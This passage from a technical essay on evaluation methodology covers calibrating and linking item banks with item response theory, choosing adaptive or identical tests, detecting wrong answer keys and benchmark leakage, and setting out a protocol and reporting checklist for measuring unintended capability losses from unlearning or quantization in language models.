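The calibration answers can also reveal wrong answer keys. Land and Bikel compared two explanations of each item's results, one in which the most capable models always choose the keyed answer and one in which they never do. Of the 200 items that most favoured the second explanation, 95 percent had wrong keys, according to a consensus of strong models. Wrong keys are especially harmful in a side-effect study because they can make a capability loss look like a gain. A model that can identify the true answer scores zero on such an item, but if it loses that ability and guesses among four options, it scores 25 percent on average.

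### Putting separate calibrations on one scale

A large bank may be too big to calibrate in one step, and researchers will want to add items later. Each separate calibration has its own zero point and unit. Linking finds the numbers A and B that convert one scale to another:

θ_ref = Aθ + B.

Difficulties convert in the same way, and discriminations are divided by A.

Li and colleagues link sets of items through shared models. They split the 5,600 items they used from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, into 50 sets and calibrated each set on the same 3,467 models, so the average and spread of the models' abilities should match across the sets. In a constructed example, the models have an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the first set, but 0.5 and 0.8 on the second. Multiplying a difficulty from the second set by A = 1/0.8 = 1.25 and adding B = −1.25 × 0.5 = −0.625 converts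 it to the scale of the first, so a difficulty of 0.9 becomes 0.5.

Subtracting ability after an intervention from ability before it cancels B but not A, so a loss of 0.8 on the second scale is a loss of 1.0 on the first. If researchers calibrated near and distant questions separately, an error in A could change the slope of the ripple curve. Mixing questions from all distances in every set would avoid this. Only unmodified models should link the scales, because unlearning may lower a model's ability on one set and not on another.

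*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Epoch AI, 2025) combines existing results to put whole benchmarks on one scale, so that we can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Such a scale is useful for tracking progress over years, but it does not show which questions an intervention made harder.

When the test-takers differ, shared items can provide the link. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for the Duolingo English Test, whose item bank changes constantly. The method calibrates each quarter's answers separately, then chooses A and B so that the shared items have similar curves in both quarters. Before the final link, it repeatedly removes the shared items that fit worst. Over four quarters, its item locations correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the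 data, though it slightly understated their uncertainty.

Duolingo had hundreds of thousands of test-takers per quarter, and the method assumes that different people take the test each time. A bank for language models would have far fewer test-takers and would probably reuse many of them. Counting a reused model's answers as new evidence would make the difficulty estimates look more certain than they are.

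### Adaptive tests or identical tests

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the model's earlier answers. Hofmann and colleagues re-estimate ability after every answer, then ask the unused item that is most informative at that ability. They tested this on checkpoints saved while training six models. With 50 items, scores fluctuated between successive checkpoints about a third as much as accuracy on random items did. The method also selected fewer items with wrong answer keys, with an average of 0.01 in a 100-item adaptive test of MMLU, compared with 0.75 in a random selection. For one model, reaching a fixed precision took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

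Li and colleagues stop the test when the standard error of the ability estimate falls to a chosen value. With a limit of 0.1, their method used an average of 41 HellaSwag items, and its ability estimates differed from those based on all 5,600 items by an average of 0.157. Normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 would give an average difference of 0.08, so the reported standard error seems too small on this benchmark. They measure ability in units of roughly one standard deviation among the calibration models, so the 41 items are not directly comparable with the 800 calculated above.

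Adaptive tests can measure change in people well. *Adaptive measurement of individual change* (2008) found them better than conventional tests under every condition it examined, while using far fewer items. *Computerized adaptive testing of population psychological distress* simulated giving a 30-item questionnaire twice. When the adaptive version stopped at a reliability of 0.88, its change scores correlated at 0.97 or 0.98 with those from all 30 items. When it stopped at 0.75, the correlation was about 0.9.

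However, *Adaptive Measurement of Change in the Context of Item Parameter Drift* points out that research on this use of adaptive tests had assumed that item properties stay constant between the two occasions. Unlearning can break that assumption by making particular questions harder. An adaptive test may then skip the damaged questions, or include many of them so that the whole loss looks like a drop in general ability. Adaptive estimates can also have errors as large as the loss we want to measure. In Wang and colleagues' study, adaptive estimates for new models within the bank's range differed from full-bank estimates by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 logits, depending on the category.

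Identical items are therefore better for detecting small losses and finding which topics they affect. Adaptive tests are better for tracking dozens of checkpoints, or for measuring a loss so large that no fixed test suits the model both before and after the change. A reasonable compromise is to choose items adaptively for the original model within each band of distance, add some easier ones, and give the changed model the same items. This does not bring back regression to the mean, because the model's answer to an item does not affect whether that item is chosen.

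Kübler and colleagues suggest another way to save computation: removing questions whose answers are unlikely to flip. They cut MMLU-Pro by almost half and kept most of the questions whose answers did flip. This is sensible for quantization, which mainly changes answers to borderline questions, but riskier for unlearning, which may remove facts that the original model answered with high probability.

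### How a bank grows and ages

An item bank eventually stops measuring new models well. Hofmann and colleagues note that items no calibration model could answer all get the same maximum difficulty, so the bank can't distinguish between models that can answer some of them. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) measures an item's headroom by the slope of its curve at the highest ability observed so far. An item with a slope near zero is usually too easy to separate stronger models, though an item far too hard for every current model would also have a slope near zero.

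Wang and colleagues add items when a new model falls outside the range of their nine calibration models. A search program combines simple requests with features that make them harder, and keeps the combinations that the new model passes about half the time. The nine models then answer these items, and the researchers estimate the new items' difficulties while keeping the existing scale fixed. For one model that refused harmful requests unusually often, the adaptive estimate had been 1.3 logits above the full-bank estimate. Adding about 50 new items reduced that gap to 0.2, but the gap for another model stayed at about 0.5.

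Their bank covers refusals, instruction-following and resistance to flattery. Factual questions are harder to extend by adding conditions, because an extra condition may test reasoning instead of knowledge. Less widely known facts would be a better source of difficulty. The calibration panel also needs stronger models over time, so that some can answer the hardest questions.

Older calibrations can remain useful for a while. Li and colleagues calibrated a science test on models released before May 2024 and applied it to 322 later ones. With their strictest stopping rule, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random selection of models.

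Questions can also leak. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that adaptive tests use the most informative items most often, and that an item no longer measures the same thing once it circulates among candidates. Test developers limit this by capping how often each item appears. For language models, the main danger is that published questions enter the training text. A model that has memorised an answer may still give it after losing the underlying knowledge, so the test can miss this side effect.

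A question may have leaked if newer models answer it correctly more often than their ability on other questions predicts, or if a model agrees with a wrong answer key. Land and Bikel found a model that agreed with 78 percent of the wrong keys they had detected, compared with 38 percent for similar models. They could not tell whether it had trained on the benchmark or its developers had tuned it too closely to such tests. Keeping part of the bank private would reduce the risk of leaks and provide a comparison for the public part.

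### The full bank and cheaper fixes

Calibrating 10,000 items on 200 models takes 2 million answers, compared with about 70 million for all of RippleBench. Writing the items may cost more than running the models. If people wrote half of the items and spent half an hour on each, they would need 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. That is hard to justify for a single study, but one bank could serve many studies of different interventions because the calibration uses only unmodified models.

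Some of the benefits are available at much lower cost.

| Partial fix | Extra cost | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the counts of lost and gained answers | Almost none | Others can test the loss properly | Size of the loss in logits, if answers are not independent |
| Average accuracy over the four correct letters | None | Effect of an uneven answer key | Differences in difficulty |
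| Sample ten answers per question from both models | Ten times the testing | Separates borderline questions from secure ones | Effects of who wrote the questions |
| Calibrate 2,000 existing questions on 12 models | 24,000 answers | Reveals large differences in difficulty between bands | Exact difficulty of single questions |

The first two fixes should be routine. The third is the best next step for a group with one original and one changed model. None of the four separates the effect of distance from the effect of authorship.

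### A protocol for a side-effect study

1. State what the intervention should change, and the smallest loss elsewhere that would matter.
2. Divide the questions into bands by their smallest distance from any target topic. Fill every combination of distance, difficulty and author, and balance the answer key in each.
3. Name the anchor items and at least one control skill, with reasons for expecting the intervention to leave them alone.
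4. Calibrate the items on unmodified models from several developers. Check for wrong keys, and use simulated answers to test the analysis.
5. Run the original model on a small sample. Use its success rate and the number of questions per topic to set the test length, and record the plan before testing the changed model.
6. Fix the prompt, scoring rule and sampling settings. In a small test by Zhuang and colleagues, changing only the prompt template moved MMLU accuracy by 2 to 10 points, while the largest effect of quantization on any benchmark was 3.2 points.
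7. Test the original model twice to measure ordinary variation, then give the changed model the same items. If the intervention involved training, also test a copy trained for as long on neutral text.
8. Check refusals, unreadable answers, letter preferences and person-fit before interpreting wrong answers as lost knowledge.
9. Estimate the general loss, the loss in each band and any extra loss on particular topics. Repeat the analysis with other plausible anchors.
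10. To make a claim about the method and not just one model, repeat the study on several base models.

### What the report should disclose

*Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (2026), a position paper, argues that researchers need results for individual questions to diagnose faults in an evaluation. A report on side effects should include those results, or at least enough detail for others to redo the main calculations:

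- The settings of the intervention, the checkpoint tested, and how much the model lost on the target itself.
- Who or what wrote the questions, when they did so, and which questions are public.
- The number of questions and topics in each band, and the share of correct answers at each letter.
- The calibration models, the response model, and the standard errors of the difficulties.
- The anchors and control skills, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing the results.
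- The exact prompts, scoring rules and sampling settings, and how many answers changed when the original model took the test again.
- For each band, the number of questions answered correctly both times, only before, only after, and neither time. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) gives these counts for its quantized models. When one model went from 8 bits to 2, they were 9, 21, 1 and 36. Readers can work out that accuracy fell from 45 to 15 percent, and that with only one gain, any estimate in logits is very rough.
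- The loss in both accuracy and logits, with standard errors, and the smallest loss the test could reliably detect.
- The number of refusals and unreadable answers before and after the change.
- Whether the uncertainty applies only to these questions or to all similar ones. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, call the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.
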